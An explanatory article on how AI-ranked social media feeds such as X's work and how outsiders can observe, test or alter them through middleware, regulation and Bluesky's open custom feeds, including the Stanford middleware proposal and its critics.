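# Third-party middleware and independent oversight of AI-ranked feeds

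## How feeds are ranked and what outsiders can do about it

Social media platforms such as Facebook, X and TikTok show each user a feed, an ordered list of posts. On the largest platforms, a ranking system made up of AI models and rules chooses and orders the posts. Billions of people read these feeds, but few know why one post appears above another. Third-party middleware is software, made by someone other than the platform, that sits between the platform and the user and changes or records what the user sees. Researchers and software developers have built such tools to study and alter feeds without the platforms' help, while legislators in the European Union and elsewhere have tried to use the law to make platforms more open.

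### From candidate posts to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, offers the best view of a working ranking system. It is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The system gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user will respond to each, combines the predictions into a score, and sorts the posts by score.

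The documentation that X (2026) published with its code in May describes two sources of candidate posts. One is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is the rest of the network, which a model searches by converting the user's history and every post into strings of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers best match the user's. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that this step gathered about 1,700 posts per request in the 2025 version of the code. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. Users never see most of the inventory, which is everything the system could have shown them.

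For each remaining candidate, a model adapted from Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, estimates the probability of various actions. X's May documentation lists fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, following the author, lingering on the post, muting the author and reporting the post. The estimates rest on what this particular user has done before. X then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

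score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

Actions that suggest annoyance, such as muting or reporting, have negative weights.

Suppose the system has three posts to rank for one user and predicts only two actions, a like and a reply. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, the code X released in August 2026 weights a like at 0.5 and a reply at about 5. The probabilities in the table are made up.

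| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Local news story | 10% | 4% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Provocative political claim | 4% | 6% | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The photo's score at the published weights is 0.5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.20, which puts it last, behind the news story and the political claim. If the weight of a reply were cut to 1, the order would reverse, even though the predictions about the user would be the same. X makes this kind of adjustment. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which walks through the August code, describes a bonus that can raise the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when author and viewer follow each other. If the holiday photo qualified, its score would rise to 0.35, moving it to first place.

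*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights in the August code multiply the predicted chance that a given viewer will take each action. A report weighs −234 and a like 0.5, but this doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as some people who read the code claimed, because the formula contains no count of likes or reports. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. Still, even a one-in-a-thousand predicted chance of a report would take 0.234 off a post's score, more than the photo's whole score in the table.

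After computing the sum, X's August code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account, and cuts an author's second post to 62.5% of its score so that one prolific account does not fill the feed. The system then selects 50 posts, checks them again for spam, violence and the like, and shows 35, with advertisements in between. The company still sets the weights and multipliers, and the table shows how much can depend on them. X's documentation presents the system as free of hand-engineered features and most hand-written rules, which is a fair description of the prediction step but not of the whole system.

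Other large platforms work on the same broad principle. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach as choosing items that the platform predicts will draw views, clicks, watch time and other engagement. The platforms' exact formulas may differ a good deal from X's.

### Why outsiders cannot work backwards from the posts

Looking at posts on X reveals very little about how X ranks them, partly because each feed is personal. The 6% in the table is a prediction about one viewer, and another viewer would have different predictions and a different pool of candidates. Observers also see only the few dozen posts that reach the screen, not the other candidates. Even a perfect record of one person's feed fits many explanations. The photo might be on top because replies count for little, or because they count for a lot and the photo received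 the mutual-follow bonus.

The formula also keeps changing. Mick, who tracks each release of the code in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, found that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, in four steps. By then the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, on the company's 2023 code release, had already noted that platforms tend to adjust such weights frequently. A study that runs for several months may therefore span several versions of the formula.

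The predictions also depend on a private log of what each user tapped, watched and skipped, and on a model that the company trained on such logs. Publishing the code does not provide either. When X released a new version of its code in January 2026, it withheld the weights "for security reasons". Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, told Engadget that researchers had the code but lacked the model needed to run it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code a "redacted" version that gives only a pretense of transparency.

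Bekavac and Mayer gave stronger evidence for this criticism. They worked backwards from the finished feed through the 2025 code, roughly 615,000 lines, tracing each decision to the component that produced it and discarding code that the live system no longer used. They found 13 dead ends, where a decision depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. They also sorted components into four classes, from those whose behavior a reader can fully reconstruct to those that appear in the code only as a name. The components that decide which posts to filter out and how to rank the rest fell into the two least inspectable classes.

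The code in that audit predates the August 2026 release, which filled some of the gaps. X published the weights again, along with more of its filtering code. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) reported that X also began testing a tool that lets some users download the labels limiting the visibility of their posts. But Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blogger's reading of the code, found that X had left out the instructions it gives the language model that detects coordinated reply spam. The release includes a small demonstration model, while the live service uses a larger one, and nobody outside X can confirm that the service runs the published code.

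X says it withholds the spam instructions because people would use them to game the system. The worry is reasonable, since Hutchinson's article appeared within days of the August release and consists largely of advice on what to post. But a company could still show auditors, in confidence, what it withholds from the public.

### Four powers of oversight

Outsiders cannot rebuild the ranking system, so they need other kinds of leverage. Four need to be distinguished, because a tool that provides one may be useless for another.

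Observation means recording what a platform shows and to whom. An observer could find, for example, that political claims fill a fifth of the feeds in a sample of users, but could not tell from observation alone whether the ranking system favored those posts or the users had followed political accounts.

Researchers test what causes what by varying one thing and comparing the results. To test the ranking system, a researcher can set up fake accounts that differ in one respect and compare their feeds. To test how feeds affect people, a researcher can randomly assign users to different feeds and measure whether their opinions or habits diverge. These two kinds of test are easy to confuse. An experiment showing that a calmer feed makes people less hostile does little to explain why the platform's own feed is less calm.

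Changing a feed means altering what a user sees without altering the platform's own system. This helps only the people who use the tool that makes the change.

Compelling a company means making it hand over data, explain its system or redesign it. This generally takes a regulator or a court, and it can affect every user of the platform, including those who have never heard of middleware.

Most research so far has relied on observation and testing. An audit in this field is a systematic outside test of how a system behaves, and nearly all platform audits examine outputs. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 such studies, only one of which, a study of news apps, had inspected source code directly. They object that output-based audits can show how a system behaves but not why. Knowing how it behaves is enough for many purposes. For example, a regulator who learns that a platform shows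 gambling posts to children can act on the finding before anyone has explained it.

### The tools

A browser extension is a small program that users add to a web browser to read and alter the pages they visit. It can observe a feed and change it, for instance by reranking, which means reordering posts after the platform has chosen them. Researchers can also test the effects of these changes by randomly assigning users different versions of the extension. An extension's access is limited, however. The one Stray and colleagues used received the top 30 to 50 items that each platform served, and it could not read or change feeds in the mobile apps.

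Researchers can observe feeds through data donation, in which users share records of what a platform showed them or holds about them. The records cover only volunteers, who may differ from other users, and leave out whatever the platform considered and rejected. Data donation still has a clear advantage over scraping, the automatic collection of data from web pages, because it captures what real people saw in their own feeds.

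Competing ranking services would let users choose an outside provider to rank their feed, much as they choose a browser. A working group at Stanford brought wide attention to the idea in 2020. Such a service could change the feed, and it could do far more than an extension that reorders the last few dozen posts if the platform shared the full set of candidate posts, which is far from certain. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* that these services need the platform's permission to work on the big centralized platforms, and that X has backtracked on granting it.

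In the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *A Taxonomy of Middleware*, Isaac Brickman separates tools that only rewrite what appears on the user's own screen from tools that exchange information with the platform's servers. Tools of the second kind depend on the platform because they normally need an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another, and the platform controls it. Brickman also sorts middleware by whether the platform actively supports the tool, ignores it, or never gave permission for it. The last case is called adversarial interoperability, where interoperability means the ability of separate services to exchange data or functions continuously.

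Legal access duties require a platform to disclose information or give outsiders access. The main example is the EU's Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules cover services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must explain the main parameters of their ranking in plain language, offer at least one feed option that does not rely on profiling the user, and give vetted researchers the non-public data they need to study systemic risks such as harm to elections. Regulators can compel platforms to comply, while researchers get a better chance to observe the platforms and users get a limited choice over what they see.

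### What "independent" means

Companies often describe outside research on their platforms as independent, but the word can cover very different arrangements. These can differ in who controls the data, who decides what to study and how, and who decides whether and when to publish the results.

A company's internal audit can draw on everything, including the company's engineers, but the company controls the audit. Anyone may study X's published code and publish their findings independently, but X chose what to include. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that some researchers saw the August code before its release but does not name them, so outsiders cannot judge how independent they were.

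Experiments vary in the same way. Stray and colleagues contrast their work with earlier studies that academics ran in collaboration with Meta, which altered Facebook and Instagram feeds by, for example, restoring chronological order or removing reshared posts. Academics can do careful work in such collaborations, but only while the company agrees to take part. Stray and colleagues didn't need a company's agreement, because they chose their own ranking methods and delivered them through their own extension. They still had industry ties. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, partly funded two of their five ranking methods and supplied the software that scored posts for both, and two Jigsaw employees are among the paper's authors. This is a milder conflict than funding from Meta or X would be, because Google owns none of the three platforms in the experiment.

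People with more access to a ranking system tend to be less independent of the company that runs it. Those who can see the whole system work for the company or with its consent, while those who need no consent see a few dozen posts at a time. Vetted access under the Digital Services Act is meant to provide both access and independence by giving outsiders a legal claim to internal data for their own questions. However, the company still extracts the data and hands it over.

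## The Stanford proposal for competing ranking services

In November 2020, a working group at Stanford University proposed that the largest platforms hand over part of the job of ranking posts to outside companies chosen by users. Giving researchers access to a platform's data, by contrast, may let them learn how it ranks posts but leaves the ranking to the platform.

### Too much power over political speech

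The Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* came from a group of scholars, led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, that the program had convened that January to study Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple. In a debate published as *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (Hendrix, 2021), Fukuyama recalled that the group began with antitrust law, which deals with economic harm, and came to see political power as the bigger problem. Google, Facebook and Twitter had become the main channels for political speech, and their reach rivaled or exceeded that of the three American television networks of the 1950s.

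The argument applies even if the owners behave well. Fukuyama (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, welcomed the removal of Donald Trump from Twitter and Facebook after the attack on the US Capitol that January, but was troubled that private companies had the power to silence a major political voice. He asked readers who trusted the platforms to imagine Twitter under a media tycoon like Rupert Murdoch instead of Jack Dorsey, its chief executive at the time. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022.

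Fukuyama (2021), in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*, judged four other remedies inadequate. Breaking up Facebook could take ten years, and one of the resulting companies would probably grow to replace it, because a social network becomes more useful to each member as others join. Congress could hardly regulate political content, given the First Amendment and the country's polarization. Letting users move their data to a rival would achieve little, since the most valuable data record how people behave on one platform, and a like on Twitter has no clear equivalent elsewhere. Privacy law might even strengthen the existing platforms, which already hold huge stores of data that new competitors would struggle to collect.

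Nathalie Maréchal, then at the research group Ranking Digital Rights, disagreed in the debate that Hendrix published. Maréchal thought the core problem was a business model built on collecting personal data and selling influence over behavior, and suspected that reformers would need to combine several of these remedies.

### From labels to the whole feed

Hogg and colleagues quote the group's definition of middleware as software and services that add "an editorial layer" between the dominant platforms and consumers. This definition is narrower than the one used in most research on feeds because it excludes tools that only record what a platform shows. The group wanted middleware to dilute the platforms' control over news and opinion by spreading it among many providers.

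Keller (2021), in an essay also titled *The Future of Platform Power*, suggests that a user might view YouTube through a racial-justice lens from a group affiliated with Black Lives Matter, add a trusted publisher's fact-checks to Google News, or browse a child-friendly Facebook from Disney. In *The Internet Beyond Social Media Thought-Robber Barons*, published by Tech Policy Press, the technology consultant Richard Reisman explained that filtering could be split off from the rest of a platform because people need to be on the same network to reach one another but don't need to use the same filter.

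The 2020 paper left open how much an outside company would take over. In the mildest version, the company would add labels to posts or search results. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* cites NewsGuard, a browser plugin that at the time rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news sources. In the most ambitious version, the company would replace the whole interface of Facebook or Google and present their data in its own way.

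Within a year the group had concluded that only the lighter version was politically feasible. Fukuyama explained that the platforms would continue the costly work of filtering out pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement, and that middleware would operate on what remained. By October 2021 the group had a prototype Chrome extension.

This retreat considerably limited what middleware could do. A label does not change the order of a feed, and a service that works on what remains cannot restore a post that the platform has already removed. Fukuyama was worried about such removals, citing reports that platforms had suppressed critics of India's prime minister, but left open what middleware should do about them. Platforms would have kept most of their power to silence people, which was half of the original complaint. The claims for middleware remained broad despite these limits, judging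 by the title of an article by Fukuyama (2023), *Why Middleware Is the Only Solution to Platform Power*.

### Forerunners

Others had proposed much of this earlier. Masnick's 2019 essay *Protocols Not Platforms* looked back to an internet built on shared technical standards, such as those for email and chat, which anyone could use to build a compatible program. Masnick wanted social media to return to that model, while the Stanford group would have kept the big platforms and added a layer on top. Keller also lists Cory Doctorow's "adversarial interoperability", Dorsey's "algorithmic choice" and her own "Magic APIs".

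Two older precedents are less encouraging. Monteiro (2026), in a law article on who governs social media, writes that the legislators behind Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, assumed that users would decide for themselves what to see. The tools for doing so never appeared. In the early 2000s the Internet Content Rating Association tried to supply some. According to Keller, a user could have subscribed to a list of blocked sites from her church, or blocked most sexual content while keeping the health pages that Planned Parenthood recommended. But no outside curators came forward, because the work was hard and thankless and they had no way to earn money from it. The web has changed a great deal since then, but the project failed even though it did not need permission from a hostile platform.

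### Keller's four objections

Daphne Keller, who directed Stanford's Program on Platform Regulation and had earlier been a lawyer at Google, supported middleware but saw unsolved problems with feasibility, payment, the cost of reviewing content, and privacy.

Keller asked whether newcomers could process a platform's data remotely and still offer a comparable service. The technologist Stephen Wolfram had told the US Senate in 2019 that they could. Fukuyama answered that nobody yet knew whether small firms could use AI to filter so much material. Hogg and colleagues later illustrated the scale with X, where people post perhaps 500 million items a day, or nearly 5,800 a second. A service that fully replaced X's ranking would have to take in and index all of them, then choose among them in a fraction of a second whenever a user opened the app. A small startup could not afford this alone.

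Hogg and colleagues describe several ways around the problem. A few large services could do the indexing for many small ones, as on Bluesky, a social network open to outside ranking. The platform could run the outside company's code on its own servers, but this would make it something like a cloud-computing provider, and few platforms would pay for that without a profit or a legal order. Or the service could reorder only the posts the platform has already picked. Researchers have since built extensions that do this, so the lightest version is feasible. The full version depends much more on the platform's cooperation than on the outside company's engineering.

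Payment is the harder problem. In Hendrix's transcript, Fukuyama asks why such services don't already exist if people want them. He answers that nobody had an economic incentive to provide them, and that Congress might have to make platforms share advertising revenue. This is hard to reconcile with the case for middleware as the politically realistic option, since a Congress too divided to regulate content would still have to force platforms to open their APIs and share revenue. Fukuyama's best reply is that middleware does not obviously favor either party, so a bipartisan deal is conceivable.

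Hogg and colleagues consider other sources of income, each with a drawback:

- **Advertising.** A service that sells ads would compete with the platform for revenue. It would also profit from holding users' attention, as the platforms do now.
- **Subscriptions.** Block Party, a tool for blocking harassers in bulk on Twitter, had free and paid tiers. It shut down the tool after losing access to Twitter's API.
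- **Small fees.** Bluesky takes a cut when users buy web domains to serve as their names on the network. Charging for each use tends to put people off, because they fear a large bill.
- **Grants and donations.** These can start a service but may not sustain it, and a billionaire's backing brings the risk of a billionaire's influence.

Block Party's history suggests that some people will pay, particularly those facing harassment, but that a platform can still destroy the business. Demand beyond such groups is uncertain because most people rarely change their default social media settings.

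Reviewing content is also expensive. Facebook employed tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages, and middleware firms could not match that. Keller suggested that they share the factual work. If a risqué Brazilian song went viral, for example, every provider could use the same translation of the lyrics and decide for itself how to rank the song. But facts and judgments are difficult to separate, so a shared database might spread the big platforms' assessments and recreate the uniformity that middleware was supposed to end.

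In the 2021 debate, Maréchal proposed a different division of work, between moderation and ranking. Moderation, meaning setting rules and removing posts that break them, takes so much specialized labor that a few large, closely supervised organizations might do it best. Ranking relies mostly on algorithms, so many providers could compete. Keller was not sure that the two still differ clearly in practice, and thought a useful provider would probably want to do both. Even so, Maréchal's division seems more workable, because a ranking service can ignore a post it does not understand, while a moderator has to decide whether the post stays up.

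Keller's last objection was that a user's friends had never agreed to share their posts with the user's chosen provider. Fukuyama proposed withholding privately shared posts, but Keller estimated that a provider might then miss the posts of more than 80% of people on Facebook. Without those posts, a provider could hardly compete with Facebook's own ranking.

### Self-chosen echo chambers

Many critics were more worried about how people would use the choice. In Hendrix's transcript, Fukuyama concedes that a "MAGA" provider would inevitably arise to amplify everything Trump said, and that middleware would reinforce existing filter bubbles. Robert Faris and Joan Donovan (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, supported giving users more control but thought Fukuyama had defined the problem too narrowly. In their view, the proposal neglected people who exploit open forums to manipulate debate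 and drive minorities out of it.

Fukuyama replied that under the First Amendment, public policy cannot aim to eliminate false or hateful speech, but it can aim to stop a few companies from amplifying it on an enormous scale. Keller reached the same conclusion with more hesitation. She acknowledged that large platforms do some things better than a million small ones would, such as finding child sexual abuse material, and that their staff work hard against disinformation. But she argued that anyone who wants platforms to stay big so they can suppress speech the government may not is relying on a power that lacks democratic accountability and could change hands.

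That reply is persuasive about what the law may forbid, but it barely addresses what would happen to users. Hogg and colleagues point out that a platform's warning label reaches everyone, while a middleware label reaches only those who opt in, and trust in fact-checkers often splits along party lines. Hiding abuse from a victim of harassment also does little to help if everyone else can still read it. How much separation would result is uncertain. The fear depends on many people switching and on those people mostly seeking agreement. If most people keep the default, the effect on public debate could be small.

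Hogg and colleagues suggest measuring whether a service tends to bring opposing groups together or drive them apart. Services that scored badly could carry a warning, receive a smaller share of revenue or lose their certification. But someone would have to choose the measures and set the thresholds, and Hogg and colleagues admit that there is "no good decider" for the most controversial questions. The Stanford group had wanted to keep any single authority from deciding which political content is acceptable, and a certification body with these powers would come close to being such an authority.

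### The regulation a market would need

By 2024 the discussion had moved from whether middleware was desirable to how to make it possible. Hogg and colleagues favored a mix of voluntary standards, legal protection for developers and pressure on platforms. In *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware*, Singh (2025) considers much stronger measures necessary. Platforms would have to give every provider access to their APIs on the same terms, and the law would bar them from offering their own ranking systems.

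The ban goes further than anything Fukuyama proposed, but it follows from how people use defaults. If Facebook's ranking is already switched on and an outside one takes effort to find, most users will stay with Facebook's. Removing the platform's ranking would force users to choose. Uniform access would prevent a platform from favoring an obedient provider or cutting off a troublesome one, as Twitter was able to do to Block Party.

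Singh also responds to the objection that a few middleware companies would soon dominate the new market. Singh draws on the antitrust cases against AT&T and Microsoft to argue that even a temporary opening spurs innovation. This argument addresses concerns about stagnation better than concerns about political power, because two giant ranking companies would have much the same influence over speech as the platforms do now.

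Singh's ban would also be harder to defend in court. Keller wrote in 2021 that middleware, unlike many other proposals, does not violate the First Amendment. The 2024 report, to which Keller contributed, was more cautious about laws that require it. That year, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, most of the Supreme Court's justices indicated that platforms have a constitutional right to apply their own editorial policies to their main feeds. Hogg and colleagues argue that a middleware law might still survive because platforms could keep offering their preferred ranking alongside the others, a defense that the ban would remove.

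### Sylvain and Zuckerman

The dispute over how much users can achieve came to a head at *Can Middleware Save Social Media?* (2026), a Knight First Amendment Institute event held in Washington on March 27, 2026. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who develops such tools, defended middleware as a "partial, incomplete, imperfect solution" but also "a way of showing that another world is possible", which could help build the case for wider reform (Tyler, 2026, *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control*).

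Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, objected that there is "a structural problem that middleware does not answer". Platforms know far more about their users than users know about them, and they use that gap to shape what people see. Sylvain warned that treating the user as the solution "doubles down on the problem we have now".

Zuckerman had cited smartphones' weekly screen-time reports as a sign that people might manage their media use more deliberately if given the chance. This is weak evidence, because the reports arrive unprompted, while people would have to find, install and perhaps pay for a ranking service. Receiving a report also does not mean that anyone changes their habits. History supports Sylvain's doubts too, since Congress relied on user control in 1996 and the platforms still came to dominate.

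But Zuckerman did not claim that middleware would be enough. The two differ mainly over whether it would build support for structural reform or reduce pressure for it. Seeing a different feed could persuade people that their current feed reflects a company's choices. Middleware could also satisfy the most dissatisfied users, who might otherwise campaign for new laws.

Monteiro would give power to users collectively instead of individually. Under this "platform federalism", user communities would hold primary authority over their own spaces, and the platform would keep only a specified list of powers. This would spare each person from having to choose a ranking service, but communities would still need some way to make the platform give up control.

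### Whether choice produces oversight

A competing ranking service lets its users change their feeds. Outsiders would learn different things about the platform's own ranking depending on which version of the service is built.

| Version | What the service receives | What it could learn about the platform's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Posts on the user's screen | Which posts the platform showed |
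| Reordering | A batch of posts the platform has picked | The platform's order within the batch, but not the posts left out |
| Full replacement | The whole inventory | What the platform could have shown, but not what it would have chosen |
| Outside code on the platform's servers | Possibly no data at all | Nothing, unless the platform releases the results |

The most powerful version, in which a service does all the ranking itself, reveals little about the platform's ranking, which the service doesn't need and may never receive. If the service received both the available posts and the order the platform would have used, it could check which kinds of posts the platform favors, something outsiders can rarely do now. Hogg and colleagues recommend running the service's code on the platform's servers, partly because the outside company would then never need to see any user data, but this would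 also leave the company with nothing to report.

Even a well-informed service would have no particular reason to publish what it knows. Its customers pay for a better feed, and because it depends on the platform for data and revenue, it has good reason not to embarrass the platform. Singh's uniform access rule would reduce the risk of retaliation but would not create a duty to disclose.

The outside services would need oversight too. Hogg and colleagues expect users to pick brands they trust without having to understand how the ranking works, which is roughly how people use platforms today. They also say it is unclear who would check the services for security, privacy and discrimination. Singh suggests licensing and auditing the services. A regulator with the power to audit outside ranking services could apply the same tests to the platforms, and the public would probably learn more about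 the platforms' ranking from those tests than from the market.

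## Bluesky, a network open to outside ranking

Bluesky, a social network for short public posts like X, comes closest to a working version of the Stanford proposal. Since 2023 it has let anyone build a feed that other members can use in the Bluesky app, alongside the company's own feeds. The network had 41.41 million users at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Transparency Report* (Bluesky, 2026). In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe these custom feeds as the first large-scale example of middleware for ranking.

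### How a post reaches an outside feed

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that lets different organizations run different parts of a social network. Some servers store people's accounts and posts. Relays collect new posts from all of those servers into a single public stream called the firehose. A custom feed is a separate service that typically reads this stream, selects and orders posts, and sends the list to Bluesky. *Custom Feeds*, AT Protocol's guide for developers, leaves the selection entirely to the service, which could even return the same few hand-picked posts every time.

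Paper Skygest, a feed run by two researchers at Cornell Tech, shows its users posts about academic papers from the accounts they follow. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes the system in enough detail to trace a post through it, such as a biologist's link to a new preprint.

1. The app saves the post on the server that hosts the biologist's account, and a relay adds it to the firehose.
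2. Skygest's software checks each new post in the firehose for a link to a journal or preprint site, or for at least three keywords typical of paper announcements. The biologist's link qualifies, so the software stores the post.
3. Every 20 minutes, Skygest prepares a new list for each user. For a colleague who follows the biologist, it takes the ten latest paper posts from each account the colleague follows, puts the newest first and keeps the top 150.
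4. When the colleague opens the feed, Bluesky's servers send Skygest a request that identifies the colleague. Skygest returns the identifiers of the first posts on the list, often 30 at a time.
5. Bluesky's servers look up each identifier and add the text, the author's name and the number of likes. They leave out posts that the authors have deleted or that Bluesky's moderation hides, and the app displays the rest.

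If four newer paper posts have arrived, the biologist's post appears fifth. Greenwood and Garg found that users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that got no higher than fifth. Skygest orders posts only by time, so the gap does not come from ranking appealing posts higher. But some users may have opened the feed to look for a friend's new post, which would exaggerate the effect of position.

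Skygest can choose from every public post on the network, so it is an example of full replacement, the kind of ranking service whose feasibility Keller had questioned. Greenwood and Garg built a first version in under two days, but it could serve only a few people at a time, and they needed several months to make it fast and reliable.

### Labels from outside services

Bluesky also lets outsiders help with moderation by running labelers, which are services that attach labels to posts or accounts. According to Bluesky's guide to its moderation system, the protocol defines a few common labels, such as those for pornography and violence, and labelers can define others. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app may hide a post, cover it with a warning or show a tag.

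The company's own labeler applies to everyone who uses its app, unless they change their settings. Users can add another labeler by opening its profile in the app and subscribing. One feed creator whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed runs a popular labeler that marks AI-generated images. Subscribers can use the labels to avoid such images, and other creators can use them to keep the images out of their feeds. Labelers are harder to build than feeds. Several free tools let people without programming skills make a feed, but a creator who wanted a labeler had to ask others to write the code.

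Researchers know less about how people use labelers than about how they use feeds. Within two months of Bluesky opening labeling to outsiders in 2024, outside services were issuing most of the labels, though the company's own labeler remained the most popular. The number of labels is a poor measure of how many people subscribe, because a single automated service can label a huge number of posts that few people see.

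### Many feeds, few of them popular

In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues scanned 33.2 million accounts and collected data on 88,302 custom feeds by 41,955 creators, more than twice the 39,639 feeds that Quelle and Bovet had counted less than two years earlier (*Bluesky*, 2024). Because Bluesky does not reveal who has viewed a feed or pinned it to their home screen, Zhou and colleagues used each feed's number of likes instead. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of feeds.

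| Likes for the feed | Number of feeds | Share of all feeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,233 | 44% |
| 1 to 10 | about 37,800 | 43% |
| 11 to 100 | about 9,900 | 11% |
| 101 to 1,000 | about 1,200 | 1% |
| More than 1,000 | 121 | 0.1% |

The most popular feed had 50,757 likes. The 121 feeds in the bottom row received at least 13% of all likes, and probably much more.

Nobody outside the company knows what share of users stay with the default feed. The feeds had a total of 1.32 million likes, so at most 4% of the scanned accounts had liked one. The actual share is probably much lower, since Quelle and Bovet found that people who liked any feeds liked about fourteen on average. But people can use a feed without liking it, and many accounts are rarely active. Greenwood and Garg put the number of daily users at just over 1 million in October 2025.

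Figures from individual services suggest that likes understate use. The most successful outside feed may be For You, which a developer who goes by Spacecowboy runs from a living room. *Serving the For You feed* explains that the feed finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same name, reported that around 72,000 people used it. Graze Social, which makes a tool for building feeds, says that it delivered 24.5 billion posts in a year. Some of those posts went unseen, because the app sometimes loads a feed before anyone opens it. Together, the figures suggest that outside feeds reach a small share of account holders but a larger share of Bluesky's daily users.

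Many creators blame the company for low take-up. Several told Zhou and colleagues that new users don't know custom feeds exist, and one complained that the app still recommends the same popular feeds as two years ago, all in English. Better promotion might help, but it wouldn't necessarily keep people coming back. Greenwood and Garg excluded Skygest users with five or fewer visits and still found that about half of the rest hardly returned after the first week. The other half used it fairly steadily for months.

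For You became the most-liked custom feed as Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper. They take this as a sign that an open system can still reproduce the personalized feeds of the big platforms. However, Connected Places, a newsletter about open social networks, notes that For You's developer has built a website where anyone can adjust the feed's settings or see what it would show other people. X offers its users no comparable way to explore its ranking.

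### Who pays, and who checks the feeds

The Stanford group's doubts about payment have proved well founded. Volunteers run most custom feeds. One creator, whose news feed is among the largest on Bluesky, earned an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year from advertisements, which make up about 2% of the feed's posts. The developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds told Zhou and colleagues that donations from about 150 supporters no longer covered server costs. Many creators accepted raising money for such costs but did not think they should need to profit personally from their feeds, especially from other people's art.

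Feed creators also face very little scrutiny. One turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that someone could buy a popular feed and use it to promote a political agenda without telling subscribers. Some tools publish the rules behind every feed they host, but most feeds reveal nothing about how they work. Full disclosure would help spammers, who could add whatever keywords a feed looks for. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing users examples of posts that a feed includes and excludes, which would reveal a change of purpose without giving spammers the exact rules.

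### Experiments without a platform's permission

Researchers have used this openness. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, argue that independent researchers can change the app, the ranking or the moderation that people encounter on live networks like Bluesky.

William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues ran an experiment with custom feeds around the 2024 US presidential election and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks. The first imitated X and Meta by favoring posts likely to draw engagement. The second showed the newest posts first. The third reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific accounts.

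Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed most strongly amplified moral outrage and political content. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) puts the increase at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase after the election for political posts alone. People with the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

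The third feed also showed fewer toxic posts than the engagement feed, but the two sources explain this differently. Northwestern University says that the feed was designed to make toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. In Kellogg Insight's article, Brady says that the team made no decisions about content and only limited the influence of extreme users. If the ranking penalized toxic posts directly, the reduction shows mainly that the feed worked as designed. If it adjusted only the weight of accounts, the reduction suggests that a small group of users produces much of the toxicity people see. In either case, the finding about enjoyment suggests that a calmer feed need not be duller.

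People who run feeds year-round have done smaller tests. Spacecowboy tested demoting popular posts in For You for a week. According to figures reproduced in Connected Places, clicks on "show less like this" fell by 8%, from 3,340 to 3,064, while the number of posts liked barely changed. Greenwood and Garg compared the likes of 796 people in the weeks before and after they first used Skygest, and found that the share going to posts about research rose by 3.5 percentage points. They did not assign people to the feed at random, so some may have started using it because they had already become more interested in research.

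Skygest also saves the first 30 posts that each of several alternative rankings would have shown a user, so researchers can compare what people saw with what they could have seen. Researchers normally can't do this on a closed platform, which hides the pool of posts it ranks.

### What the company still controls

Bluesky is open mainly in what outsiders can add, while the company still controls most of what a new user sees. New users start with its app and its Discover feed, and Çelebi (2026) reported in January that improving Discover was a priority for the year. Discover has long had the advantage of private data on what people click and view. In October 2025 the company began sending outside operators some of this data, but only about activity in their own feeds. A new feed therefore starts with very little data, while Discover can learn from the company's whole audience.

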